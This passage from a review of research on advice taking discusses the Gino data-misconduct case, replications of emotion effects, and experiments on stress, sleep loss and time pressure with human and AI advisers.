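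### The Harvard case

Three professors who examine the data behind published research on the blog Data Colada took their concerns about Gino's work to Harvard in 2021. They reported evidence of suspected fraud in four studies, each from a different paper (Behavioral Scientist, *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*). One paper, from 2012, was on whether people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in. The other three, named in Harvard Business School's investigation report (2023), were on dishonesty and creativity (2014), inauthenticity and feelings of impurity (2015), and the moral side of professional networking (2020). These papers are easily confused with the advice research because the anxiety paper also dates from 2012 and appeared in the same journal as the networking paper.

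The committee found Gino responsible for the alleged misconduct and recommended that Harvard dismiss her, as Isaac reported in The Harvard Crimson. Its findings were unanimous except on the 2012 signing paper, according to Poets&Quants (2024). Journals have retracted all four papers. Harvard placed Gino on unpaid leave in June 2023 and revoked her tenure in May 2025. No other Harvard professor is known to have lost tenure since at least the 1940s, according to *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino* (Lee, Mao and Paulus).

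Gino maintains in her court filings that she has never "falsified or fabricated data" (quoted in Byrne, 2025, *Claiming Francesca Gino Falsified Evidence, Harvard Sues Her For Defamation*). Her lawyer called the investigation a charade and said that no co-author or research assistant whom the committee interviewed believed she had changed data. In an August 2026 filing, her lawyers argued that Harvard had never proved misconduct and cited testimony that she had abandoned studies when the data did not support her ideas (Ethier, 2026, *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question*).

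Gino sued Harvard and others for $25 million in August 2023. On 2 November 2026 a federal judge, Myong J. Joun, ruled for Harvard without a trial on all eight of her remaining claims. He wrote that no reasonable jury could find that Harvard had revoked her tenure "dishonestly or without a reasonable basis" (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). He also stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*).

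Later that month Gino asked the court to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that there is no final judgment yet. Harvard's defamation claim against Gino is still pending, as is its request for sanctions over evidence that it says she destroyed. The defamation claim alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset to clear herself, which she denies.

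The 2012 advice paper appears to have no retraction notice or expression of concern, though readers who plan to rely on either advice paper can check the journal's page. Harvard has not cleared either paper. Its inquiry examined allegations about particular studies, and its policy generally covers only the previous six years. The inquiry treated three of the four papers it examined as recent enough because Gino had cited them within that time.

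The committee's findings are still a reason to be less confident in results that only Gino could vouch for. It is hard to say how much less confident, and new experiments are a better way to judge whether those results hold than anyone's estimate of her honesty.

### Anger and gratitude with new participants

*Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, Kalker's 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, repeated much of the 2008 design. She recruited 152 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed 151. A writing task replaced the film clip. Each participant wrote at least 300 characters about an event that had made them angry, one that had made them grateful, or a normal day. They guessed the weight of the person in each of five photographs, and the advice was always the person's true weight.

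The writing task produced strong feelings. On the 0-to-8 scale used in the 2008 experiments, the angry group reported an average anger of 5.0 and the grateful group an average gratitude of 6.4. The weight of advice hardly differed between the grateful (0.312), neutral (0.288) and angry (0.283) groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. The table compares the differences between groups with those from 2008. The 95% confidence intervals were calculated from the means, standard deviations and group sizes in the thesis.

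| Gap in weight of advice | 2008, experiment 1 | 2008, experiment 2 | Kalker | 95% interval for Kalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful minus angry | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.029 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| Grateful minus neutral | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.024 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Neutral minus angry | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.005 | −0.06 to 0.07 |

A study that finds no difference is informative only if it was large enough to find one. With n people in each group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is, in standard deviations, about

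2.8 × √(2/n)

With 50 people per group, the thesis study could reliably detect a gap of 0.56 standard deviations. The weights given to advice had a standard deviation of about 0.17, so that is a gap of about 0.10. The study would almost certainly have detected gaps of 0.26 to 0.38, so it is strong evidence against a gratitude effect of the original size, at least in these conditions.

The later study is weaker evidence about anger, because the original gap between neutral and angry participants was only 0.08 to 0.10, and the later study had roughly a 70 to 85% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The 2008 estimate is also imprecise. In the first experiment, the interval around the gap of 0.10 runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so a true effect of 0.04 or 0.05 would be compatible with both studies.

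The difference between angry and grateful people's accuracy is much larger at the weights reported in the first 2008 experiment than at Kalker's. Suppose the decision-maker and the adviser are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 100. At the 2008 weights, an angry person has an expected squared error of 72 and a grateful person 51. At Kalker's weights, the figures are 59 and 57.

In the thesis, the neutral group, who described a normal day, reported about as much gratitude (4.3) as neutral feeling (4.2). This makes the comparison between the grateful and neutral groups unreliable, but not the one between the grateful and angry groups, whose feelings were far apart. Nobody could watch the participants, and some paused partway through, perhaps long enough to calm down. They earned $0.85 regardless of accuracy. The work is a student's thesis, not a journal article, and its F statistic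 of 0.70 doesn't match the printed means and standard deviations, which give about 0.4, though both values are far from significant.

Kalker also left out 30 pairs of estimates in which the participant had moved away from the advice. This could hide part of anger's effect, so she repeated the analysis including those pairs and allowing negative weights. The averages became 0.306, 0.275 and 0.244, the order expected from the 2008 paper, but the gap between grateful and angry participants was still only 0.06 and not significant.

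Kalker also told angry and grateful participants to imagine that the advice came from the person they had just written about. This should have made an effect easier to find, because it made the emotion integral, which Gino and Schweitzer expected to increase its influence. Yet the two groups gave the advice about the same weight. Perhaps few of them took the instruction seriously.

Kalker also ran a regression on the feelings people reported instead of the group they were in, and this result also contradicted the original account. The weight of advice was higher by 0.017 for each extra point of gratitude and by 0.013 for each extra point of anger, but the original account predicts that it should be lower with more anger. This does not show that anger makes anyone more receptive, because people who give high ratings to any feeling may also be people who use more advice.

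### An account based on the adviser's ability

The 2008 explanation was that angry people distrust others and grateful people trust them. De Hooge, Verlegh and Tzioti (2014) proposed a competing account in *Emotions in advice taking*. They argued that an emotion's effect can be predicted from whether it is positive or negative and whether it is about oneself or someone else. Across five experiments, using several ways of producing the emotions and measuring the use of advice, they found that the effect of a positive or negative emotion depended on whom it was about. The adviser's perceived ability mediated this effect.

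Tzioti's 2010 doctoral dissertation, *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice*, reported three experiments on an earlier version of this idea. Gratitude is positive and about another person, so it should make an adviser seem more able, while anger should make an adviser seem less able. Pride is also positive, but it is about one's own competence, so a proud person should feel less need for an adviser. Shame is about one's own failure, so it should make people more willing to listen.

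The dissertation also varied whether the emotion was related to the adviser. The table shows the results alongside the two accounts' predictions. It gives both weights for any emotion that appeared in two experiments.

| Emotion | Ability account | Trust account | Weight when the adviser was involved in the emotion | Weight when the adviser was a stranger to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude (positive, about another) | More advice | More advice | 0.71 and 0.42 | 0.44 and 0.22 |
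| Anger (negative, about another) | Less advice | Less advice | 0.37 and 0.04 | 0.53 and 0.24 |
| Pride (positive, about oneself) | Less advice | Little change | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Shame (negative, about oneself) | More advice | Little change | 0.30 | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 90 students played a junior marketing manager who had to forecast three months' sales of two new coffee blends. They wrote for about ten minutes about an event that had made them very angry or very grateful. A colleague then offered a forecast. Some students imagined the colleague as the person from the event, and others as someone they had never met. In the second experiment, 88 students decided whether to launch a potato chip in Italy after reading a story meant to make them angry or ashamed. In the third, 86 chose a branding strategy for ice cream after a story meant to make them grateful or proud. In the second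 and third experiments, students answered on a slider from 0 to 100, so Tzioti could calculate a weight of advice even though the task was a choice.

The two accounts make the same predictions about anger and gratitude but different ones about pride and shame. In Gino and Schweitzer's account, pride is about one's own actions, so it should not affect how people see an adviser. But proud students in the dissertation gave the advice of the colleague in the story a weight of only 0.08, while ashamed students gave it 0.30. This favours the ability account and counts against the simpler idea that good moods make people more open to advice and bad moods make them less open.

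They also differ on whether an angry person doubts the adviser's goodwill or competence. A record of accurate advice might win back someone who doubts the adviser's competence, but perhaps not someone who doubts the adviser's goodwill.

The ability result is less surprising than it seems, because the stories in the second and third experiments gave readers reasons to judge each colleague's ability. In the anger story, a colleague called Thomas had offered help with a personal problem and made it worse. In the gratitude story, a colleague called John had worked hard on a difficult project that then succeeded. Even a calm reader would rate Thomas's judgment below John's. So when students gave Thomas's advice a weight of 0.04, they may have been responding to what they knew about him, with anger having little effect. This is less of a problem in the first experiment, because the students wrote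 about events of their own, though they may also have expected bad advice from someone who had treated them unfairly.

The interaction between the emotion and the adviser's involvement is clear in all three experiments, with p-values of about 0.01 or lower. Tzioti also reports that each of the four emotions significantly changed the weight given to advice when the adviser was involved. But by the usual two-sided test, the printed F statistics support this for only two of the six comparisons, gratitude in the first experiment and anger in the second.

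Only the results for strangers bear on the 2008 findings, because in those the emotion was incidental. In the coffee experiment, angry students gave a stranger's forecast a weight of 0.53 and grateful students gave it 0.44, the reverse of the 2008 result. With about 22 people in each group, this reversal could easily be due to chance, but it would be very unlikely if grateful people truly gave advice at least 0.34 more weight than angry people did. None of the three experiments had a neutral group, so they cannot show whether anger or gratitude affects the weight given to advice differently from an ordinary mood.

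The coffee experiment and Kalker's thesis also conflict. In both, participants were asked to imagine that the adviser was the person who had angered or pleased them. The gap between grateful and angry participants was 0.34 in the coffee experiment and 0.03 in the thesis. The thesis had more than twice as many people in each group, but the students in the coffee experiment spent longer on the writing and imagined a work colleague rather than an anonymous guesser.

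### Confidence in one's own competence

The 2012 explanation for anxiety's effect was that anxious people doubt their own estimates and therefore rely on the adviser's. Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2017), who had no connection to the original data, found support for the second half of this explanation, that people who think themselves less competent take more advice. Their paper, *Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*, reports three studies with 793 participants in total. They preregistered the third study and have published the data and analysis code for all three.

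Researchers studied a personality trait called agency, which covers independence, dominance and a firm belief in one's own competence. In the first study, 191 students estimated 100 flight distances between European capitals. Their adviser was a real person, chosen for having exactly average accuracy among 146 earlier participants. The students should therefore have given the advice a weight of about 0.5, but on average they gave it 0.22.

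More agentic students gave advice less weight, although the correlation was weak (−0.16). It was −0.29 among the 105 students who had never taken part in an advice experiment. The use of advice was more closely related to beliefs about competence, with a correlation of −0.35 for how competent the students thought they were at the task and 0.46 for how competent they thought the adviser was. Both beliefs helped to explain why more agentic students took less advice.

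So the study supports a link between the weight people give advice and both their beliefs about themselves, emphasised in the anxiety paper, and their beliefs about the adviser, emphasised by de Hooge and colleagues. Schultze and colleagues also cite earlier work in which narcissistic people took less advice because they thought less of the adviser's expertise. None of this shows that a passing emotion changes either belief. The students rated competence after the last of the 100 estimates, so some may have rated the adviser highly because they had been following the advice.

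Agentic students were more likely to keep their first estimate unchanged, but among those who revised it, agency made no detectable difference to how much they changed it. If anger or anxiety works through the same beliefs, it may change how many people dismiss advice outright without much changing how far the others adjust.

Across the three studies, more agentic people also made more accurate first estimates, so their self-belief was partly justified and some of their resistance to advice was reasonable. Confidence that comes from an unrelated film or memory is not a good reason to resist advice.

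### Where this leaves each emotion

A brief, unrelated experience of gratitude probably does not double the weight people give a stranger's advice. The upper end of Kalker's interval is an effect of about 0.10, compared with the 0.26 to 0.28 reported in 2008, and the coffee experiment's result was in the opposite direction. Gratitude towards the adviser may well matter more. Two of Tzioti's experiments suggest this, although one used a story that also made the adviser look competent, and the thesis found almost no effect.

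The effect of incidental anger was originally modest and now looks small or absent. A reduction of a few hundredths in the weight given to advice would fit both the 2008 results and the thesis. Anger at the adviser has somewhat better support, since it was associated with less use of advice in two of Tzioti's experiments. Someone planning for an angry decision-maker therefore needs to know whom the person is angry with. A good adviser may lose influence if the anger is at them, particularly if their own mistake caused it, but there is little reason to expect this if the anger is at a rival or the news.

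Pride and shame have been studied much less than anger, but the results come from outside the disputed papers. They suggest that a decision-maker who has just succeeded may be harder to advise than one who has just failed, at least when the adviser saw the success or failure. The dissertation's evidence for this is one experiment on each emotion.

The effect of anxiety is the hardest to judge because Kalker and Tzioti both left it out, so their data neither support nor undermine the 2012 results. The proposed mechanism, self-doubt, is plausible because people who doubt their own competence do take more advice. It is therefore reasonable to expect anxious people to use advice moderately more, but the reported rise of 0.15 to 0.25 in the weight they give it is not a safe estimate. The claim that anxious people cannot tell good advisers from bad deserves less confidence. Two of the key comparisons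 in the original paper missed the usual threshold for significance, and the research on competence gives no reason to expect that self-doubt would stop people from noticing an adviser's faults.

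## Acute stress and lack of sleep

Experiments on stress and sleep loss indirectly test the claim that anxiety makes people rely on advice. They come from researchers who had no part in the disputed papers. Stressful procedures usually make people anxious, so if an unrelated worry raises the weight of advice by 0.15 or more, stress should have a similar effect. One early experiment found that it did, but a larger and more careful one found no effect. A night without sleep increased the weight of advice by about 0.09.

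### How researchers produce stress

The body responds to a threat at two speeds. Heart rate and sweating rise within seconds and return to normal within minutes of the threat ending. A slower response releases cortisol, which frees stored energy and holds back functions such as digestion. Cortisol peaks 20 to 40 minutes after the stressful event starts and can stay high for 40 to 60 minutes after it ends, according to *Social learning under acute stress* (Cingl, 2018).

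The Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an unresponsive panel, sets off both responses. It produces a stress response in about 80% of adults, according to *Little evidence for a role of facial mimicry*. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) gave participants five minutes to prepare a speech applying for their dream job, five to deliver it and five to count down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17. On another day, the same people did a harmless version, in which they talked about their hobbies and counted up from 0 in steps of 15 with no panel watching.

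### Why researchers expected more reliance on others

Cingl expected stress to make people more receptive to other people's choices, partly on evolutionary grounds. Animals that live in groups are more likely to survive a predator if they flee or fight together. According to a related theory, "tend and befriend", stressed people, especially women, look after others and seek company. *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress* cites several experiments in which stress made people more cooperative and trusting. Stress also reduces activity in the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in deliberate reasoning, which could make it harder for people to work out their own answer. Earlier studies had also found that people imitate others more under severe time pressure.

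Research on organisations suggests that they tend to concentrate decisions at the top under stress. If small groups do the same, stress should make subordinates defer more to their leader and make the leader listen less to them.

### The threat of tear gas

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested this on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student saw his partner only on video. The partner was either a lieutenant, who outranked the student, or a seaman, whom the student outranked. The task was to say which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. The student chose, saw his partner's choice and then made a final decision. The researchers picked patterns with no right answer and arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time.

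Half the students believed a small amount of tear gas would enter the room while they worked. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents to make this convincing, but no gas came. When the partner was a lieutenant, students switched to his choice in 43% of disagreements without the threat and 59% with it. When the partner was a seaman, they switched in 27% and 41%. The threat therefore made higher-ranking and lower-ranking students more willing to listen by about the same amount.

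The threatened students in Driskell and Salas's study reported feeling more panicky and more excited than the others, so Cingl goes too far in saying that the paper gives no evidence that the students were under stress. But they reported this only after the task, and Driskell and Salas took no bodily measure, so it's unclear whether cortisol rose.

The experiment also changed more than the level of stress, because the threatened students heard that only their own final score would count for the team. Driskell and Salas suggest that these students may have followed their partner to share that responsibility. Because the patterns had no right answer, the experiment can't show whether the extra switching was wise.

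### Two bags of marbles

Cingl's experiment is the most careful test of whether acute stress changes the weight people give to others' judgments. It had 140 participants, mostly students of economics, management or related subjects, and used a task in which the right weight can be calculated.

In each round, a computer picked one of two bags at random. One held mostly blue marbles and the other held mostly yellow, in the same proportion. Participants saw the colour of a few marbles drawn one at a time from the chosen bag (the private signals), and after each draw they used a slider to show how likely they thought each bag was. They then saw which bag one or more other players thought more likely (the public signal) and set the slider again. They earned more for putting a higher probability on the correct bag.

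Suppose the blue bag holds seven blue marbles and two yellow ones, and a player has seen one blue marble and two yellow ones. The probability that the marbles came from the blue bag is then 2/9, or 22%. Another player, who has seen three separate draws, thinks it is the blue bag. Someone with three draws picks the right bag 87% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability of the blue bag rises to 66%, and the first player should switch to the blue bag. Cingl chose the numbers of marbles and draws so that other players' choices could often outweigh a player's own evidence.

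Participants played five paid rounds before the stress procedure and eight after it. Half went through a group version of the Trier test, seven at a time. The other half, the control group, read a scientific text aloud together and recited simple number sequences. Cortisol almost doubled in the stressed group and fell slightly in the control group. The stressed group also had a heart rate about 10 beats a minute higher and felt worse and more nervous.

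The analysis compared how much each group's answers changed from early to later rounds, then tested whether stress had changed responses to other players' choices more than responses to marbles. The outcome was the slider's distance from the 50/50 mark in the direction of the latest signal. This distance averaged about 24 points after another player's choice. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

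| Effect of stress, in slider points | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| On responses to marbles | −0.05 | −1.9 to 1.8 |
| Extra effect on responses to others' choices | −0.02 | −1.9 to 1.8 |
| The same extra effect, allowing for the strength of the signal | 0.70 | −1.1 to 2.5 |

So stress could have pushed people towards others' choices by 2 points or so without the experiment showing it, but probably not by 3 or more. The slider's position also reflects the player's own marbles, so these points can be compared only roughly with a weight of advice. In the anxiety experiment that gave everyone advice, the reported weight of advice rose from 0.36 to 0.51, or by about two fifths. If stress increased the pull of others' choices by the same proportion, the effect would fall outside all of these intervals as long as a choice normally moved the slider by more than about 6 points. In the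 example above, a choice should move it by 44 points.

The result was the same when Cingl looked only at people whose cortisol had clearly risen, or measured stress by the change in heart rate or nervousness instead of by group membership. Stress also did not make participants' answers noticeably less accurate, so they had no reason to rely on others more than before.

Cingl suggests two effects might have cancelled out. Stressed players may have wanted to follow other players more but trusted those players' choices less, knowing they had been through the same ordeal. Participants may also have learned the task so well in the first five rounds that they did it by habit, which stress disturbs less than reasoning.

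The two experiments also differ in ways that could explain why only the first found an effect. The Navy students expected gas while they were deciding, but Cingl's participants had already finished their interviews. The students knew their partner's face and rank, and had only his opinion and their own impression to judge by. Cingl's participants saw small coloured bags on a screen and had evidence of their own.

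*The effect of acute stress response on conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), a more recent experiment with 115 medical students, also found no significant effect of stress on how readily they adopted conspiracy interpretations of information they hadn't seen before, although the stress procedure raised their cortisol substantially. The experiment didn't test how people use advice, but it counts against the idea that stress makes people generally more suggestible.

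### A night without sleep

Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, kept 46 students awake for 24 hours and let another 50 sleep normally. The sleepless group spent the night in the laboratory, where assistants made sure nobody dozed off or drank coffee. In the morning, both groups did a judge-advisor task with 30 flight distances between European cities.

Two advisers took turns giving advice. Participants knew that one had ranked 7th for accuracy among 100 earlier participants and the other 52nd, so the weaker adviser was average. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average, and the weaker adviser's by 55%.

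Overall, sleepless students gave the advice a weight of 0.43 and rested students 0.34. The difference was clear for the average adviser (0.12, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.18), but for the better adviser it could be due to chance (0.06, −0.02 to 0.14).

Whether the sleepless students were right to take more advice depends partly on how much worse their own judgment had become. Their first estimates were off by 51.7%, compared with 45.5% for the rested students, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.074). The table shows the two advisers separately. The errors are calculated from the reported averages. The optimal weights are calculated using the square of each average error as the variance, assuming the estimates are unbiased and independent.

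| Adviser and group | First error | Final error | Weight of advice | Rough optimal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th, rested | 43% | 24% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Ranked 7th, sleepless | 50% | 23% | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ranked 52nd, rested | 48% | 39% | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Ranked 52nd, sleepless | 54% | 49% | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With the average adviser, the sleepless students' loss of accuracy justified giving the advice about 0.06 more weight, and they gave it 0.12 more. But the rested students had given the advice far too little weight, so the whole increase brought the weight closer to the right level. The increase was also reasonable given what the students knew, since advice from someone ranked 52nd out of 100 deserves about half the weight.

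With the better adviser, the sleepless students' final estimates were as accurate as those of the rested students. With the average adviser, the sleepless students improved by about 5 points and the rested students by about 8, even though the sleepless students had seemed to use more of the advice. The difference in improvement may be due to chance (p = 0.138). The sleepless students may also not have used more advice at all, because Häusser and colleagues' measure of its weight, like the one in the 2008 experiments on anger, ignores the direction in which each estimate moved. Tired people who typed in a careless second estimate would look more receptive to advice without being more accurate.

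Sleepless students still gave the better adviser more weight, by 0.19 compared with 0.25 among rested students. Häusser and colleagues suggest that relying on others may have been a deliberate way to cope. They did not measure confidence, but they cite earlier studies in which tired people became less confident as their performance fell.

### Stress when time runs out

Stress can also make a person's own decisions worse, which changes how much advice they ought to take. Doroc and colleagues tested how stress affected the decisions of 42 people who had no adviser. Participants saw eight items, each with a weight and a dollar value, and had 40 seconds to say whether some combination of them would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Each person made 72 decisions after the Trier test and 72 on another day after the harmless version.

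The main results come from the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose under stress. For each standard deviation of extra cortisol, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.1). The effect in this group was about the same on hard and easy problems, although Doroc and colleagues had expected more harm on harder ones.

They then noticed that participants had used the full 40 seconds on over a third of the problems. On those problems, a one standard deviation increase in cortisol was associated with a 4.5-point drop in accuracy, compared with a non-significant 0.7-point drop on the others. Stressed participants who ran out of time also tended to answer "no", as if they had given up on finding a combination. When a combination existed, their accuracy was 57%, close to guessing and 25 points lower than when they answered in time. In the control session, running out of time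 was associated with a drop of only about 7 points.

An adviser who is right 75% of the time could be very useful to someone in that position. If the adviser's errors are independent of the other person's, the adviser is right in 40% of disagreements with someone who is 82% accurate, so that person should usually keep their own answer. Someone who is 57% accurate should usually switch, because the adviser is right in 69% of their disagreements.

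The link with time pressure needs confirming, because Doroc and colleagues found it while exploring the data and had not preregistered the study. They also gave everyone the same time limit, so the problems on which people ran out of time may have been the ones they found confusing. Follow-up experiments are under way, according to Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* (2026).

### Stressed people with AI advisers

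Few experiments have tested how stress affects the use of AI advice. In Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, 36 people read about a mild, moderate or severe COVID-19 emergency and spent three minutes imagining they were in it. They then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock, and could change each choice after seeing a recommendation from an AI called NAO.

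The high-stress group trusted NAO less than the low-stress group did (3.69 against 4.66 out of 7), but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted its advice. When choosing supplies for a group of people, highly stressed participants switched to NAO's choice in 55% of disagreements, compared with 30% for the low-stress group. With 12 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference is about −4 to 54 points, so the experiment provides very little evidence about the size or even the direction of the effect. Six highly stressed participants said in interviews that they had relied on NAO when choosing for others because they thought it would know better than they did what most people need. If the difference in switching is real, stated trust is a poor guide to how stressed people use advice.

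McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, used the full Trier test. Participants tried to learn a pattern while receiving advice alternately from a reliable AI and an unreliable one. Both stress and a cash incentive affected how much they relied on the reliable AI, and the incentive had the larger effect. Neither had much effect on reliance on the unreliable one. Participants took longer to reject AI advice than to follow it, and stressed participants who were offered the incentive were the slowest to decide. This suggests that overruling a good adviser takes extra thought, which people with a deadline may not have time for.

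### Feeling anxious and having high cortisol

These results may be compatible with the reported effect of anxiety, because feeling anxious is only loosely related to cortisol levels. A review cited in *Coping with Stress in Athletes* found that only about a quarter of studies using the Trier test reported a significant correlation between cortisol and how stressed people felt. Small samples may have hidden some real correlations, but those that researchers do find can be weak. In Cingl's experiment, the correlation between the rise in cortisol and nervousness was 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

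The effects of stress on mood and cortisol also last for different lengths of time. In the experiment by Doroc and colleagues, participants felt worse 15 and 25 minutes after the stress procedure began than they did in the control session, but by 45 minutes the difference was no longer significant. Their cortisol was still higher at 65 minutes. Someone who receives advice an hour after a stressful event may therefore feel calm while their cortisol is still raised.

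Anxiety and cortisol could affect advice taking by separate routes. Anxiety is supposed to work through self-doubt, which a person is aware of. Cortisol may make people's decisions worse without their noticing, which would give them no reason to look for help. In Bednarik and Schultze's terms, their p would rise above 1. Sleep loss would then resemble anxiety more than high cortisol, because tired people seem to know that they are performing badly. This is a guess, since none of these experiments measured confidence.

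It also doesn't fully explain Cingl's result. Those participants were more nervous and had higher cortisol, and the more nervous ones gave others' choices no extra weight. Their nervousness may have worn off during the eight rounds, or anxiety may affect advice-taking less than the 2012 paper reported. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using drugs to suppress the bodily response during the Trier test, a method that *The effects of suppressing the biological stress systems on social threat-assessment* used to study how people judge social threats. Adding an adviser to that design would show whether people who feel stressed take more advice when their cortisol stays low.

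## Time pressure with human and AI advisers

In the experiment by Doroc and colleagues, which had no adviser, stressed people made their worst decisions when they ran out of time. In experiments with an adviser, people with less time often rely somewhat more on advice they see immediately. Whether this makes their decisions worse depends on how badly they would have done alone and whether they can still tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

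### Three effects of a deadline

A deadline makes people's own judgment worse, so advice deserves more weight if the adviser is as good as before. People who realise this should follow both right and wrong advice more often, and they should lose less accuracy under the deadline than people without an adviser.

A deadline also leaves less time to check advice. A doctor who has too little time to compare a recommended diagnosis with the patient's symptoms has to accept or reject it largely on trust, so the decision depends less on whether the diagnosis is right.

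Advice takes time to read and think about, so people who already have an answer can save time by ignoring it, whether it is right or wrong.

| What the deadline does | Following of right advice | Following of wrong advice | Benefit of having an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one's own judgment worse | Rises | Rises | Grows |
| Leaves less time to check advice | Stays level or falls | Rises | Shrinks |
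| Makes advice too slow to use | Falls | Falls | Shrinks |

All three can happen at once. If worse judgment makes people follow more advice while the time it takes to read it makes them follow less, their overall rate of agreement may not change.

### More reliance or worse discrimination

Under the definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis use, people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and they must act on the difference. A deadline could make people follow more advice without reducing their ability to tell the two apart. It could also reduce that ability.

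Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right on 70 of them. Because there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The table shows this person's results without a deadline and two possible sets of results with a deadline.

| Situation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
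|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 56 of 70 (80%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 65 | 77 |
| Deadline, more reliance | 63 of 70 (90%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 77 | 79 |
| Deadline, worse discrimination | 56 of 70 (80%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 77 | 65 |

With either deadline, the person follows the AI 77 times and overreliance rises. But the person makes two more correct decisions than before with one deadline, and twelve fewer with the other. Accepting every recommendation without checking would produce 70 correct decisions, more than the person makes in the case with worse discrimination.

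Psychologists can separate the two changes with a measure from signal detection theory:

discrimination = z(rate of following right advice) − z(rate of following wrong advice)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Without a deadline, discrimination is 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. It stays at 1.37 when the only change is that the person relies more on the AI, but falls to 0.32 when the person treats right and wrong advice more alike. Most of the experiments below report only one of the two rates, or neither.

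### Copying competitors against the clock

*Imitation under stress* (Buckert, Oechssler and Schwieren, 2014) tested whether people copy others more under time pressure. In groups of three, 63 male students each ran a firm that sold the same product as the other two. In each of 15 rounds they chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total production rose. Between rounds they could either see what their two competitors had produced and earned or use a calculator to work out the profit from different quantities, but not both.

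A third of the students had a time limit, which started at 40 seconds in the second round and fell by 2 seconds each round to 14 seconds. Students who missed it paid a fine equal to about half the profit they could expect in a round. By the end of the game, the time-limited group's cortisol was higher than the control group's, relative to each student's starting level. The two groups' heart rates did not differ significantly.

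Students with the time limit copied the exact quantity of the previous round's most profitable firm in 21.7% of their choices, compared with 10.2% in the control group. If all three firms keep copying the most profitable one, production rises to 33 units each and profits fall to zero. If each firm instead responds as well as it can to the other two, each produces 25 units and earns 600 points a round. Average profits were 352 points with the time limit and 516 without it.

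The evidence on copying is weaker than the evidence on profits. The test of copying treated every choice as independent, even though students in the same market reacted to one another and each condition had only seven markets. When Buckert and colleagues compared the conditions in a single regression, they found no significant difference in how students adjusted their quantities.

The competitors were also not advisers, since none of them recommended anything. The experiment does suggest that a deadline could increase the use of other people's answers because copying a number takes less time than working one out. Another group had no deadline but had to keep answering quick questions about the colours of words. They copied in 13.3% of their choices, which was not significantly more than the control group, so a shortage of time may matter more here than divided attention.

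### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested professionals on a task from their own work. In their online experiment, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test.

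Each expert assessed 20 images alone. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a 10-second countdown ran for half the images. The AI was a real image-recognition system that was very accurate on about half the images and made sizeable errors on the rest.

| Measure | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
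| Average error with the AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The rise in weight was statistically significant (p = 0.017) and may have been justified. The countdown increased the experts' average error by 13%, so their error variance rose by about 27%. If the AI was as accurate as an unhurried expert, the optimal weight on its advice would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, almost exactly matching what the experts did. The AI was probably at least that accurate, because its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's in 297 of 531 comparisons.

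The AI also reduced the average error more under the countdown (3.1 points) than without it (1.8 points). We would expect this if deadlines mainly harm people's own judgment, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

These figures are an uncertain measure of the weight the experts gave the advice. The experts made their first estimates two weeks before they saw the advice, and the measure, like the one in the 2008 experiments on anger, ignores the direction of each change. People in a hurry probably give less consistent estimates, so the countdown could have raised the measured weight without making anyone rely more on the AI. A regression that takes direction into account gave a similar result, with the AI's influence rising from 0.41 to 0.48. But a hurried first estimate is a poorer guide to what the expert thought two weeks later, and the regression can wrongly attribute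 the difference to the AI.

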